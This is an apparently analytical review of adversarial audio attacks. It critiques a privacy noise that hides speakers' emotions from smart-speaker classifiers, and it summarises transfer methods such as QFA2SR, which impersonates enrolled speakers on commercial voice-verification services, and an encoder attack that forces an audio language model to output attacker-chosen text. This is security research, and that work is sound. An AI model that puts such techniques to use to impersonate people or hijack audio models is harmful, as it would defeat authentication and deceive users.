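Tournaments favour good candidates without removing all the others. The two worst can never win, because each always faces at least one better opponent. In a large population, the winner comes from the better half seven times out of eight. Wins from the worse half keep some variety in the population, which is useful because a mediocre candidate may contain one very effective tone.

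Crossover can combine such tones. If one parent has a good tone at 400 Hz and another has one at 3,000 Hz, a child may receive both. For mutation, the program first rescales every number from its own range to between 0 and 1, so that any number can replace any other. A rescaled value of 0.5 stands for 2,050 Hz as a frequency and about 0.023 as an amplitude.

If this description is literal, crossover and mutation only rearrange values from the starting population, so the population's size limits how finely the search can tune a tone. Twenty candidates would supply 240 values. Used as frequencies, these would be 16 Hz apart on average, and selection would soon eliminate many of them. Testa and colleagues do not report their population size.

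Forty generations on the RAVDESS recordings took about 20 hours.

### The fitness score

Write p(x) for the surrogate's softmax score for the true emotion of clip x, and S for the set of clips used to score a candidate δ. The deception score is

deception(δ) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(0, p(x) − p(x + δ)) + b · M.

The first term is the average fall in the true emotion's score. A clip on which the noise raises that score counts as 0, so it does not offset falls on other clips. M is the number of clips on which another emotion now scores higher than the true one, and b is a bonus of 50 for each such clip.

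The transcription score is 0 if the noise changes the transcript of even one clip, or if the recogniser's confidence on any clip drops below a set threshold. Otherwise it is 1 minus the average fall in confidence. The fitness is the product of the two scores:

fitness(δ) = deception(δ) × transcription(δ).

Here is an invented example with five clips, assuming that all transcripts stay correct and that no confidence falls below the threshold.

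| Clip | Score of the true emotion | Fall | Misclassified | Recogniser's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen command, angry | 0.62 → 0.20 | 0.42 | yes | 0.96 → 0.90 |
| Sad | 0.80 → 0.25 | 0.55 | yes | 0.98 → 0.90 |
| Happy | 0.90 → 0.70 | 0.20 | no | 0.94 → 0.90 |
| Fearful | 0.75 → 0.52 | 0.23 | no | 0.97 → 0.91 |
| Neutral | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.00 | no | 0.95 → 0.94 |

The true emotion's score falls by 0.28 on average, and the two misclassified clips add 100, so the deception score is 100.28. The recogniser's confidence falls by 0.05 on average, which gives a transcription score of 0.95. The fitness is 100.28 × 0.95, or about 95.3. If the recogniser transcribed "kitchen" as "chicken" in a single clip, the fitness would be 0.

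The deception score depends almost entirely on the number of misclassified clips, because each one adds 50, while the average fall in score can never exceed 1. The imbalance grows with the number of clips, since the formula averages the falls but adds up the 50-point bonuses. The falls therefore matter mainly at the start, before any candidate has misled the surrogate, and later in choosing between candidates that mislead it equally often.

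Testa and colleagues included the bonus to get more misclassifications rather than more confidence in the existing ones. The bonus may reduce transfer, because a clip scored 0.36 for "happy" and 0.35 for "angry" gets the same bonus as one scored 0.95 and 0.01. The score therefore barely rewards pushing clips well past the surrogate's boundary, although doing so helped perturbations transfer in the image experiments of Tramèr and colleagues. But the bonus also favours noises that work on many clips, which are less likely to depend on an accident of one recording.

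The rule about transcripts is very strict. If each clip independently had a 99% chance of keeping its transcript, a candidate would pass 82% of the time with 20 clips but only 37% with 100. Without a rule like this, the search could drown out the speech. But as long as all the transcripts stay correct, the formula allows a large loss of confidence. In the example, misclassifying a third clip would improve the fitness even if the transcription score fell from 0.95 to 0.64, provided that no clip dropped below the threshold.

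The score does not depend on which wrong emotion the surrogate predicts. According to Syracuse University, the group hopes to make later versions present every emotion as neutral. That would make the method a targeted attack, with a bonus only for the prediction "neutral".

### Why its makers expect the noise to transfer

Testa and colleagues argue that a given group of people expresses emotion mainly in certain frequency bands. In their account, the search finds these bands by trial and error and places the tones there, so any classifier that judges emotion by the same bands should fail, whatever its features or network. They also say that noise in the spectral domain is intrinsically transferable. This claim is too strong, because every added sound changes the spectrum, including the perturbations that failed to transfer between speech recognisers.

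To illustrate the argument, they used Kernel SHAP, which estimates how much each part of an input contributes to a model's score. It hides different combinations of frequency bands and records how the score changes. Suppose a classifier gives "angry" a score of 0.62 with bands A and B present, 0.40 with only A, 0.30 with only B and 0.10 with neither. Adding A raises the score by 0.30 if B is absent and by 0.32 if B is present, so A's contribution, called its Shapley value, is the average, 0.31. B's Shapley value is 0.21, and the two values add up to the full rise from 0.10 to 0.62.

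In one example, an Amazon Echo Dot recorded an angry utterance from one foot away. Without the noise, the classifier labelled it "angry", and the frequency bands that contributed most to that label were around the second and fourth formants (resonances of the vocal tract) and above 4,000 Hz. Adding a noise of three tones changed the label to "happy", and the bands that the tones affected now counted against "angry".

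This example is consistent with the explanation, but it covers only one utterance on one classifier, which the paper does not identify. Transfer involves several classifiers, so the explanation requires them to rely on the same bands. Testa and colleagues could have computed the Shapley values for many utterances on the surrogate and all seven targets. If the explanation is right, the noise should work best on the targets that depend most on the bands its tones cover.

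The example also doesn't quite show masking. If the tone only hid the evidence in a band, the band's contribution should shrink towards zero, because hiding that evidence again would make little difference. Here the contribution became negative, so the tone counted as evidence against anger. Such a tone can also transfer, but only if it causes similar errors in other classifiers, which depends more on what they learned than on which frequency bands carry emotion in speech.

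The reported frequencies are also inconsistent. Testa and colleagues write that the three tones correspond to the important bands, which include those above 4,000 Hz, but their search allowed no tone above 4,000 Hz. They describe another noise as overlapping the sixth formant. A simple model that treats a man's vocal tract as a tube has resonances near 500, 1,500 and 2,500 Hz, continuing in steps of 1,000 Hz, which puts the sixth near 5,500 Hz, also above the limit. Either some of the illustrated noises came from a search with a wider range, or the tones match the bands less closely than they imply.

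The study lacks a random-noise control. This matters because emotion classifiers trained on clean recordings may perform poorly when any steady tone is added, which would produce transfer without any match between the tones and the speakers. The control would have taken little extra work. If the program draws its starting candidates at random, as such programs usually do, they are already random three-tone noises within the same limits. Testing some of them on the targets, at the same loudness as the final noise, would have been enough.

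*PRIVACY AGAINST ACOUSTIC RECOGNITION OF EMOTION* (2026), a US patent application for the method, gives the same explanation and illustration. Its broadest claim covers any device that creates such noises from samples of the users' speech and plays them over later speech. The claim does not mention a surrogate.

### Tailoring to the speakers

Testa and colleagues first tried to evolve a noise that would work for any speaker, but a noise evolved on the 24 actors of RAVDESS did not work well enough on the two actresses of TESS. The paper gives no success rate for this test.

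They therefore divided the search into two stages. Forty generations on RAVDESS produce a set of "factory default" noises, and ten more adapt these to recordings of the people who will use the device. In the experiments, a tenth of the TESS clips stood in for the users' recordings, or about 180 clips before removing those that the surrogate or the recogniser got wrong. The test clips were other utterances by the same two actresses, so the main tests can show that the noise works on new sentences and new classifiers, but not that it works on new speakers.

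In a real home, the method adds a stage after the ten generations. The device plays the best few noises at several volumes and records them, because the room and the casing alter the sound. The program then mixes these recordings digitally with the users' speech and keeps the combination of noise and volume with the highest fitness.

The failure on TESS fits the idea that different people express emotion in different bands. It also counts against the suspicion that any steady tone would fool the classifier, unless the noise failed because it spoiled the transcripts. The evasion success rate counts those cases as failures too. But TESS differs from RAVDESS in its sentences and recording conditions as well as its voices. Testa and colleagues could have isolated the effect of the voices by evolving a noise on 20 of the RAVDESS actors and testing it on the other four, who speak the same two sentences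 in the same studio.

As further evidence for differences between speakers, they show the noise for a group of three men and two women next to the noise for a group of five women. The tones lie at different frequencies. However, two runs of a random search on the same group can also produce different tones. Only repeated runs would show whether the difference between groups is larger than that between runs.

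Tailoring also requires an emotion label for each of the users' recordings, which Testa and colleagues suggest getting from an existing classifier. If a household used the surrogate, the labels would always match the surrogate's own predictions, so the check that removes misclassified clips would remove nothing. If the surrogate had misclassified an angry command as happy, the search would then reward a noise that changed the prediction from "happy" to "angry", the emotion the noise should hide.

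## How far the emotion-masking noise transferred

Testa and colleagues tested their three-tone noise on seven emotion classifiers that they had not used to evolve it. In most tests they added the noise to the recordings with software, and in the rest they played it from a loudspeaker beside an Amazon smart speaker.

### The test recordings

Testa and colleagues evolved the noise on RAVDESS, tailored it on 10% of the TESS clips, and tested it on another 80%, or 1,440 clips before exclusions. They kept the last 10% for retraining any target classifier that did badly on TESS. They split the clips by sentence and balanced each part between the two actresses.

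None of the test sentences had therefore been used in the search, but all the sentences are very similar. Each is "say the word" followed by one of 200 words, so a new sentence differs from an old one by only one word. The speech is also acted.

The evasion success rate (ESR) is the share of clips that the target misclassifies with the noise and Vosk still transcribes correctly, among clips the target classified correctly without it.

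| Target | Network | Features | Classes | Accuracy without noise | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Flair | 2-layer perceptron | MFCC, chroma | 4 | 66.5% | 85.4% |
| Speech Emotion Analyzer (SEA) | 18-layer convolutional | MFCC | 10 | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Speech Emotion Classification (SEC) | recurrent and convolutional | mel spectrogram | 8 | 91.6% | 68.8% |
| CNN-MAA | convolutional with attention | mel spectrogram or MFCC | 8 | 95.2% | 66.8% |
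| TDNN | time-delay network | mel spectrogram | 8 | 67.8% | 69.0% |
| ResNet | residual network | mel spectrogram | 8 | 77.3% | 68.3% |
| wav2vec | convolutional and dense | wav2vec | 4 | 96.3% | 30.4% |

### Which differences mattered

One table in the paper lists mel spectrograms as the input of CNN-MAA, but the appendix lists MFCCs. MFCCs seem more likely, because the discussion of other attacks also groups CNN-MAA with the MFCC classifiers. CNN-MAA had an ESR of 66.8%, and if it does use MFCCs, it differs from the surrogate only in its network. SEA, which differs in both network and classes, reached 67.5%. The three targets that share the surrogate's classes but differ in network and features reached 68.3% to 69.0%.

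The noise worked about as well on mel spectrograms as on MFCCs, which are computed from them. The five rates are too close to rank. Each has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points if it comes from about 1,000 clips.

Data Flair has the highest ESR and the wav2vec target has the lowest, though both differ from the surrogate in network, features and classes. Both have four classes, so the number of classes does not predict the ESR either. Testa and colleagues call the results on SEC, TDNN, ResNet and wav2vec particularly significant because these targets resemble the surrogate least, although the noise failed on about 70% of the clips with the wav2vec target.

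The paper does not give the ESR on the surrogate, so it is unclear how much effect the noise lost in transfer. The random-tone control is also missing, and an ESR of 68% would be weak evidence of transfer if three arbitrary tones reached 60%.

The target's accuracy without noise predicts the ESR better than its features or classes do. Less accurate targets almost always had higher ESRs, with a rank correlation of −0.96. This may be because a classifier that often fails on clean speech gets many of its correct answers by a small margin, so a small disturbance can change them.

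This pattern is less firm than the correlation suggests. When Testa and colleagues tested countermeasures, they again measured the ESRs without one, using what they describe as the same data and noise. The results should have been identical, but the ESR was 83.9% for Data Flair, 65.6% for ResNet and 35.8% for wav2vec. With this second set, the correlation falls to −0.75. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. All the rates also come from one noise, and another run of the search might produce a different order.

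### Why the wav2vec target held out

The wav2vec target's learned features could explain its low ESR, but its training data probably also differed from that of the other six targets.

Testa and colleagues write that they took the targets from public repositories or trained them on IEMOCAP, a dataset of acted dialogues. The targets' label lists cast doubt on their statement that the data for evolving the noise, training the targets and testing were completely disjoint. Six of the seven targets can output "calm", which is a label in RAVDESS but not in IEMOCAP or TESS, so these six were probably trained at least partly on RAVDESS. TDNN and ResNet, which Testa and colleagues built themselves, have exactly the eight emotion labels of RAVDESS. The noise was also evolved on RAVDESS recordings, and the surrogate has the same eight labels.

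The wav2vec target is the only one without "calm", and all four of its labels appear in IEMOCAP. The target's low ESR may therefore come from its features, its separate training data or both. Testa and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by training a wav2vec classifier on RAVDESS and a mel-spectrogram classifier on IEMOCAP.

The target's 96.3% accuracy is also surprisingly high for a model trained on IEMOCAP, since Mousavi and colleagues report 67% to 72% for large self-supervised models on the same four emotions in that dataset. The 96.3% was probably measured on TESS, perhaps after the target was retrained on the reserved tenth. If so, the wav2vec target had already learned from the two test voices, which may have made its predictions harder to change. The paper does not identify which targets were retrained.

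Self-supervised models can be vulnerable to transferred perturbations. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) found that speech recognisers built on them are unusually vulnerable, and named self-supervised learning as the main cause.

### Comparison with random answers

Because the ESR requires a correct transcript, a target can misclassify a larger share of clips than its ESR. At least 85.4% of Data Flair's clips kept their transcripts, so the difference there is at most 14.6 percentage points. If the same limit holds for the other targets, the five with ESRs near 68% misclassified at most about 84% of their clips. Uniformly random guessing would misclassify 87.5% with eight classes and 90% with ten.

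The wav2vec target misclassified at most 45% of its clips, far below the 75% expected from random guessing among four classes. Only Data Flair, which also has four classes, did worse than random guessing.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) and the normalised mutual information (NMI) add some detail. An MCC above zero means the classifier gave more correct answers than expected by chance.

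| Target | MCC with noise | NMI with noise | Wrong answers, as the paper describes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Flair | 0.093 | 0.174 | spread fairly evenly |
| SEA | 0.290 | 0.241 | spread fairly evenly |
| SEC | 0.144 | 0.089 | over 80% sad or angry |
| CNN-MAA | 0.220 | 0.243 | over 68% angry or surprised |
| TDNN | −0.135 | 0.150 | spread fairly evenly |
| ResNet | −0.121 | 0.108 | mostly sad |
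| wav2vec | −0.289 | 0.361 | 52% happy, 28% angry, 27% neutral |

The five targets with nearly equal ESRs differ by this measure. SEA, SEC and CNN-MAA, which are more than 91% accurate without noise, gave more correct answers than expected by chance, while the less accurate TDNN and ResNet gave fewer. This fits the idea that accurate targets are harder to mislead, if the MCC and the ESR were calculated on the same clips.

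Data Flair's high ESR may come partly from its label list, which shares only "happy" and "fearful" with the TESS clips. With equal numbers of happy and fearful clips and at most 14.6% correct answers, an MCC above zero requires more than 70% of the answers to be "calm" or "disgust", which are always wrong for these clips. The noise may therefore have pushed the speech towards those two labels, which is easier than making the classifier confuse happiness with fear. If so, the wrong answers were not spread evenly.

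Other parts of the description are inconsistent too. Testa and colleagues write that over 80% of SEC's errors fell under "sad" or "angry", but in the same passage they say that SEC strongly favoured "happy". The shares for wav2vec add up to 107%. They also write that the noise significantly lowered both measures on every target, but their table gives only the values with noise.

### Playing the noise in a room

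For the tests with real devices, Testa and colleagues played TESS clips through a loudspeaker at several distances from an Amazon Echo or Echo Dot. A second loudspeaker, touching the device, played the noise. They then downloaded Amazon's recordings and transcripts, so the ESR used Alexa's transcripts instead of Vosk's. They tailored this noise using a quarter of TESS instead of a tenth and tested it on half.

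| Distance of the speech | ESR, Echo | ESR, Echo Dot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 foot | 81.5% | 81.2% |
| 2 feet | 82.0% | 80.4% |
| 3 feet | 75.6% | 76.9% |
| 5 feet | 74.3% | 73.8% |
| 9 feet | not tested | 71.0% |

Alexa's word error rate stayed below 2%. Each sentence had four words, so fewer than 8% of the clips could have contained an error, and the commands remained usable. The loudest noise measured 50 decibels in a room with 46 decibels of background sound.

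The recordings and transcripts came from Amazon's equipment, but the emotion labels came from a classifier that neither the main text nor the appendices name. If it was the surrogate, these tests show how well the noise survives in a real room but give no evidence of transfer. The paper's conclusion mentions an ESR of 0.738 "against an Amazon Dot", which is easy to misread as a result for an Amazon emotion classifier. Testa and colleagues did not test one.

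The experiment also needed recordings of the speech without the noise, but the paper gives no error rate for this condition. A loudspeaker, a room and a device's microphones all change a voice, so an emotion classifier may fail on such recordings even without the noise. Any misclassified clip with a correct transcript counted as a success, so the ESRs may include errors that the noise did not cause.

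On the Echo Dot, the ESR fell by 10 percentage points as the speaker's distance increased from 1 foot to 9 feet, and the word error rate hardly changed. This is puzzling, because the noise should become more effective with distance. It always comes from a loudspeaker touching the device, while the direct sound of the voice falls by 20 · log10(9), or about 19 decibels, over that range. Perhaps the device suppressed the tones more strongly when the speech was faint. Testa and colleagues describe the loss as minimal and do not discuss the cause.

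Testa and colleagues also played the speech from eight directions around the Echo Dot. At 9 feet, the ESR averaged 71.5% and ranged from 60.4% to 77.2%. It was lowest where the voice and the noise came from nearly the same direction, which they attribute to worse transcripts. At 5 feet, the average was 85.4%, higher than the 73.8% in the distance test, although both tests used the same clips. The rates for individual directions are all multiples of 0.4%, which suggests 250 clips and a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap of nearly 12 points.

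In the last test, a Raspberry Pi, a small inexpensive computer, detected the word "Alexa" and started the noise about 0.15 seconds later. The ESR was 73.8%, compared with 76% for the same noise at the same volume without the automatic trigger. The delay evidently had little effect, which is unsurprising because the tones last for several seconds.

### Why the gradient attacks scored zero

Testa and colleagues compared their noise with five other attacks. Three of these distort the spectral envelope of the speech, and they had lower ESRs than the noise on every target. The other two, projected gradient descent and the fast gradient sign method (which takes a single step along the signs of the gradient), had ESRs of 0% on all seven targets.

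These two attacks altered the features of each clip, and more than 90% of the clips were misclassified before the features were converted back into sound. The conversion garbled the words so badly that the recogniser could not transcribe them, so the ESR had to be 0% however the targets classified the clips. The result is therefore not evidence that gradient attacks fail to transfer. It would have been fairer to backpropagate through the front end, change the waveform directly and report the misclassifications separately from the transcripts.

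*STAA-Net* (Chang, Ren and colleagues, 2024) did change the waveform, and used four emotion classifiers that take raw audio. Emo18 and Zhao19 are small networks with about a million parameters each, while the other two use wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM and have about 90 million each. DEMoS contains Italian speech in seven emotions, and the researchers used four emotions from IEMOCAP. Within each dataset, all four classifiers had the same training clips and classes.

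The researchers compared projected gradient descent with their own method, STAA-Net, which trains a second network to turn any recording into a perturbation in one pass. Both attacks changed only some of the audio samples in a recording, by at most 0.05 on DEMoS and 0.01 on IEMOCAP. The table gives the percentage of test clips on which each attack succeeded, with results for direct attacks on the surrogate in bold.

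| Dataset and surrogate | Attack | Emo18 | Zhao19 | wav2vec 2.0 | WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEMoS, Emo18 | gradient descent | **67.8** | 52.7 | 27.7 | 12.6 |
| DEMoS, Emo18 | STAA-Net | **78.5** | 53.6 | 41.3 | 28.4 |
| DEMoS, wav2vec 2.0 | gradient descent | 74.2 | 65.1 | **99.1** | 33.6 |
| DEMoS, wav2vec 2.0 | STAA-Net | 78.1 | 82.4 | **76.1** | 52.1 |
| IEMOCAP, Emo18 | gradient descent | **80.3** | 61.3 | 41.1 | 40.4 |
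| IEMOCAP, Emo18 | STAA-Net | **71.2** | 79.2 | 46.4 | 51.2 |
| IEMOCAP, wav2vec 2.0 | gradient descent | 54.4 | 47.5 | **91.8** | 35.7 |
| IEMOCAP, wav2vec 2.0 | STAA-Net | 61.9 | 54.6 | **65.3** | 45.6 |

Gradient perturbations thus transfer between emotion classifiers, even from a small network to a self-supervised model. The success rates do not seem to include clips that the models already got wrong. Otherwise, the attack that changed a single sample per clip would have had a high success rate, because Emo18 misclassifies about a fifth of the clean DEMoS clips and half of the clean IEMOCAP clips. Instead, it almost never succeeded.

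Transfer seems to depend more on how easily a target is misled than on how similar it is to the surrogate. WavLM resembles wav2vec 2.0 far more than Emo18 does, yet on DEMoS the gradient perturbations made on wav2vec 2.0 misled Emo18 more than twice as often as they misled WavLM. Without an attack, WavLM was 92% accurate and Emo18 was 79% accurate. The seven targets in the study by Testa and colleagues show the same tendency.

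The table doesn't clearly show whether a simple surrogate is better than a complex one. For attacks on WavLM, wav2vec 2.0 was the better surrogate on DEMoS, and Emo18 was better on IEMOCAP. In each case, the better surrogate's perturbations also changed more samples, so they may have been more successful because they were louder. With gradient descent, wav2vec 2.0's perturbations changed 23% of the samples on DEMoS and Emo18's changed 10%. On IEMOCAP, the figures were 16% and 29%, respectively.

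Chang and colleagues describe SNRs of about 17 decibels on DEMoS as imperceptible, but they calculate SNR from the highest peaks of the speech and the perturbation, so it doesn't depend on how many samples change. If STAA-Net moved 6% of the kitchen command's samples by the full 0.05, the SNR by the usual power formula would be about 18 decibels. If it moved 25% of the samples by the IEMOCAP limit of 0.01, the SNR would be about 26 decibels.

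Some of these perturbations were therefore probably quieter than the three tones, and those made on Emo18 misled the wav2vec 2.0 classifiers on 28% to 46% of clips. The ESR of 30.4% is not directly comparable with these figures, because Chang and colleagues made a separate perturbation for every clip, did not require a correct transcript, and trained surrogate and target on the same data. A noise that has to work on any sentence and leave the words intact is harder to make.

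### Transfer with the same features and classes

Ren, Han and colleagues (2020) kept both the features and the classes fixed in *Enhancing Transferability of Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Lifelong Learning*. Their three convolutional classifiers, CNN-4, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all used log mel spectrograms of the DEMoS recordings and distinguished the same seven emotions. The researchers trained an attack network against one classifier and tested its perturbations on the other two.

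The table gives the unweighted average recall, which is the percentage of correct answers in each class, averaged over the classes. Random guessing would score 14%, and lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Classifier used to train the attack | CNN-4 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-4 | 21.9 | 46.1 | 54.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 56.0 | 42.1 | 20.7 |

Changing only the network therefore removed much of the effect. The other classifiers used the same features, classes and training data, but were still correct about half the time. Training the attack on both CNN-4 and VGG-16 helped only a little, lowering ResNet-50's recall to 49.1%, compared with 54.5% after training on CNN-4 alone.

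Ren and colleagues conclude that shallow surrogates produce more transferable attacks than deep ones. Their results on the development clips support this, with a recall of 39.3% for attacks from CNN-4 on ResNet-50 and 68.8% in the opposite direction. But on the test clips the figures were almost equal, at 54.5% and 56.0%. On VGG-16, the only target the two attacks shared, the deeper surrogate did slightly better. The perturbed spectrograms were never converted to audio, so the experiment does not show whether the perturbations would still work as sound.

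*A Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks against Speech Emotion Recognition Models* (2024) tested white-box and black-box attacks in different languages on emotion classifiers that combine convolutional and recurrent layers. All the attacks greatly reduced performance, with only minor differences between languages and between male and female speech. This gives some reason to think that the emotion-masking noise could work beyond two English-speaking actresses, but noise tailored to particular voices may depend more on the speaker than those attacks did.

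### Newer emotion models

No independent group seems to have repeated Testa and colleagues' experiment, and the models they targeted are small by current standards. Researchers have experimented on larger models since 2025, but to answer different questions.

In 2026 tests, Mousavi and colleagues used the target models' own gradients to make perturbations much quieter than the emotion-masking noise. These cut the accuracy of emotion classifiers built on the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM to about 1%. The low ESR on Testa and colleagues' wav2vec target therefore doesn't show that large self-supervised models are hard to mislead in general.

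Audio-language models, which take speech and answer in text, can also judge a speaker's emotion, but they have no fixed label set unless the user's question supplies one. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) developed a universal perturbation that makes Qwen2-Audio, a public model of this kind, produce text chosen by the attacker. They needed only the encoder, which turns sound into features, and not the language model behind it. The perturbation worked across recordings and speakers. The attack is at most a partial form of transfer, because the surrogate was a component of the target. It also targeted the model's text output in general, not its judgement of emotion.

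In *Audio Editing Features as User-Centric Privacy Defenses*, Soumik, Mithsara and colleagues (2025) tried to hide emotion from language models as well as ordinary neural networks. They changed the pitch and tempo of recordings with a popular phone app and report that this obscured the emotion in three datasets. Their method involves no optimisation, so it needs no surrogate. It also changes the recording after the user has spoken, whereas a smart speaker picks up the voice directly. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether noise developed on a separate emotion classifier also hides the emotion in speech from an audio-language model.

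## Techniques that make a perturbation less specific to its surrogate

Perturbations usually lose much of their effect on models other than their surrogate, and researchers mostly blame overfitting. An attack adjusts a recording to fit one fixed network, so it can overfit that network much as a network can overfit its training recordings. *QFA2SR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that one second of speech gives an attack 16,000 numbers to adjust, compared with 784 in a small image of a handwritten digit. With so much freedom, the optimiser can exploit details that only the surrogate has.

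An attacker can make a perturbation less specific to its surrogate by optimising it on several models and several altered copies of the recording at once. Other options are to disturb features that many speech models compute, or to distort the speech according to a rule with only one or two settings.

### Averaging over surrogates and altered recordings

With K surrogates, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

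Σ_k average over T of f_k(T(x + δ)), with every sample of δ between −ε and ε.

Here f_k is low when the attack succeeds on surrogate k, and T is a random change to the recording, such as an echo.

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the parts that the surrogates share add up, while the parts specific to each one partly cancel. Suppose the gradients of any two models, including the target, have equal length and a cosine of 0.2, as in the earlier example. The cosine between the average of K surrogate gradients and the target's gradient is 0.2/√(0.2 + 0.8/K). Four surrogates raise it from 0.2 to 0.32, so a perturbation can be 4 decibels quieter and have the same effect. However many surrogates the attacker adds, the cosine stays below 0.45, because part of the target's gradient is not shared with the surrogates.

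QFA2SR applies this idea to speaker recognition. The systems it attacks score how well a voice matches each enrolled speaker and accept the best match if its score exceeds a threshold. The attack perturbs a recording of someone who is not enrolled until the surrogates accept it as a particular enrolled speaker. The attacker needs recordings of that speaker, but not the ones the target stored at enrolment.

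Chen and colleagues first measured transfer between nine open-source systems using one surrogate at a time. The perturbation could change each sample by up to 0.02. In 64 of the 72 pairs of systems, the target accepted the voice as the chosen speaker less than 6% of the time. Five of the systems were convolutional networks with the same features (spectrograms), training data and scoring method, yet transfer between them never exceeded 4.8%. The highest rate, 47.1%, was from an x-vector system, which used MFCCs, to ECAPA-TDNN, a newer network that used log mel energies, a different scoring method and less training data. A shared front end was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. Perturbations transferred almost perfectly between the ResNets of Deng and colleagues, but those networks had only two labels.

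QFA2SR makes three changes to a basic gradient attack. One is to maximise the chosen speaker's score alone, instead of using the cross-entropy loss common in image attacks. Cross-entropy can fall simply because the other speakers' scores drop, which doesn't help if the chosen speaker's score stays below the threshold.

QFA2SR also combines several surrogates. It subtracts the running mean from each surrogate's loss and divides the result by the running standard deviation. This works better than giving the raw losses equal weight, because some systems produce scores between −1 and 1 while others produce unbounded scores, and the largest scores dominate the sum.

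Finally, the attack alters the recording at random before each surrogate processes it. It may add an echo or white noise, change the speed, silence short stretches or remove single frequencies. It also stretches the features in time or blanks out some of their frames and bands. At every step, it averages the loss over five random draws.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on each of the nine open-source systems, using the other eight as surrogates. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the target accepted the voice as the chosen speaker when the surrogates and target had the same enrolment recordings.

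| Target | Best single surrogate | Eight surrogates, equal weights | Eight surrogates, balanced losses | Balanced losses and random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 47.1 | 58.0 | 66.6 | 93.5 |
| x-vector, MFCC | 39.1 | 47.5 | 64.6 | 95.1 |
| x-vector, log mel | 5.8 | 13.4 | 12.3 | 28.9 |
| i-vector | 11.9 | 21.7 | 19.7 | 56.4 |
| ResNet-34 for verification | 2.2 | 6.7 | 34.5 | 66.0 |
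| ResNet-18 for verification | 0.6 | 0.0 | 13.8 | 41.0 |

The full attack was at most 0.7 decibels louder than the single-surrogate attack, so loudness does not explain the gain. The comparison favours the single surrogate, because Chen and colleagues picked the best one after seeing the results, which an attacker without access to the target cannot do. However, the surrogates for each target ResNet included three other ResNets trained on the same data, so transfer to a completely unfamiliar design may be weaker.

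Chen and colleagues tested each random change separately on the two x-vector systems, this time with different enrolment recordings. Without changes, the transfer rate was 23.7%. White noise raised it to 40.6%, small speed changes to 38.1%, echoes to 36.3%, and removing frequencies to 31.0%. Combining all the changes raised it to 64.1%.

The strength of the changes also matters. White noise 30 decibels below the speech had no effect, whereas noise almost as loud as the speech worked best. Varying the speed by up to 5% helped, but varying it by up to 30% cut the rate to 10.0%, well below the rate without changes. The altered copies must differ enough to make the perturbation less specific to the surrogate, but the surrogate must still recognise the speaker in them. Chen and colleagues chose the settings on this pair of systems, so the rates for the pair are somewhat optimistic.

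Random changes to the clip can harm an attack that has no exact gradients. FakeBob estimates gradients from changes in the surrogate's scores, and the random changes made these estimates unreliable. Its success rate on one commercial service fell from 17.5% to 3.8%. The genetic search of Testa and colleagues does not estimate gradients, but it might need to test each candidate on many more altered clips for random changes to help.

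### QFA2SR on commercial systems

For the commercial tests, Chen and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen on open-source systems and used four surrogates. On Microsoft's speaker-recognition service, the basic attack succeeded in 18.9% of attempts. The new loss raised this to 27.2%, the combination of surrogates to 42.8%, and the random changes to 89.6%.

The full attack succeeded 27.4% to 99.5% of the time across four commercial services. It succeeded least often when impersonating a chosen speaker of whom the attacker and the service had different recordings. It succeeded most often when the recordings were the same and the attack could be accepted as any of ten enrolled speakers, a setting in which the basic attack already reached 61.2%.

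Three of the services returned scores without a decision, so Chen and colleagues set the thresholds at the point where false acceptances and false rejections were equally common. A bank could choose a stricter threshold, which would stop some of these attacks.

When perturbed recordings were played to three voice assistants from 1.5 metres away, 46% to 70% of the attacks succeeded. For two of the assistants, an attack counted as successful if the assistant responded within a permitted number of tries, so the success rate for a single playback may be lower.

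The surrogate does not need the target's full list of speakers. In another test, Chen and colleagues enrolled only the chosen speaker in the surrogates but 1,000 speakers in the targets. The success rate was slightly lower on some targets than with ten enrolled speakers. This fits the earlier point that a targeted attack requires both models to have the wanted class, but not to share the other classes.

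The perturbations are fairly loud, with an SNR of about 11 decibels, so their amplitude is more than a quarter of the speech's. The perturbed recordings scored about 1.2 on PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality whose best score is about 4.5. Chen and colleagues call the perturbations imperceptible, but their listening test asked only whether two recordings came from the same speaker, so it doesn't show that people can't hear the noise. In 76.7% of answers, listeners said that the perturbed voice and the chosen speaker were different people.

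Even at this level, masking is unlikely to explain the targeted results, because hiding the features of an impostor's voice would not normally make it resemble one particular person.

### Moving a speech representation

A class score is specific to one task and label set, but a model's earlier features may be useful for many tasks. The label-free attack of Wu and colleagues was designed only to change such features. Two newer attacks on speech recognisers also use a general speech representation, but they still depend on a transcript because they keep the surrogate recogniser's loss.

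Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, add a second term to an ordinary targeted attack:

total loss = attack loss + β · (1 − cos(E(x + δ), E(y))).

E stands for the features from a lower layer of WavLM, and y is a recording of the sentence the attacker wants the recogniser to output. The added term moves the perturbed recording's features closer to those of y. Jin and colleagues argue that the lower layers describe basic acoustic patterns that many recognisers use, whereas deeper layers depend more on how a particular model was trained.

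They made perturbations for 200 clips on DeepSpeech2 and tested them on two commercial recognisers and Whisper large-v3. They applied their method to Carlini and Wagner's attack, Yakura and Sakuma's version of it for playback in a room, and FAAG, a faster attack. Each table cell gives the value without the added term, then with it. Quality is an automatic rating from 1 to 5.

| Basic attack | Alibaba, success | iFlytek, success | Whisper, success | SNR in decibels | Quality |
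|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 12.5% → 38.5% | 26.0% → 62.0% | 29.5% → 60.0% | 8.8 → 8.8 | 1.71 → 1.72 |
| Yakura and Sakuma | 22.0% → 40.5% | 36.5% → 64.5% | 38.5% → 60.0% | 7.6 → 8.1 | 1.87 → 1.87 |
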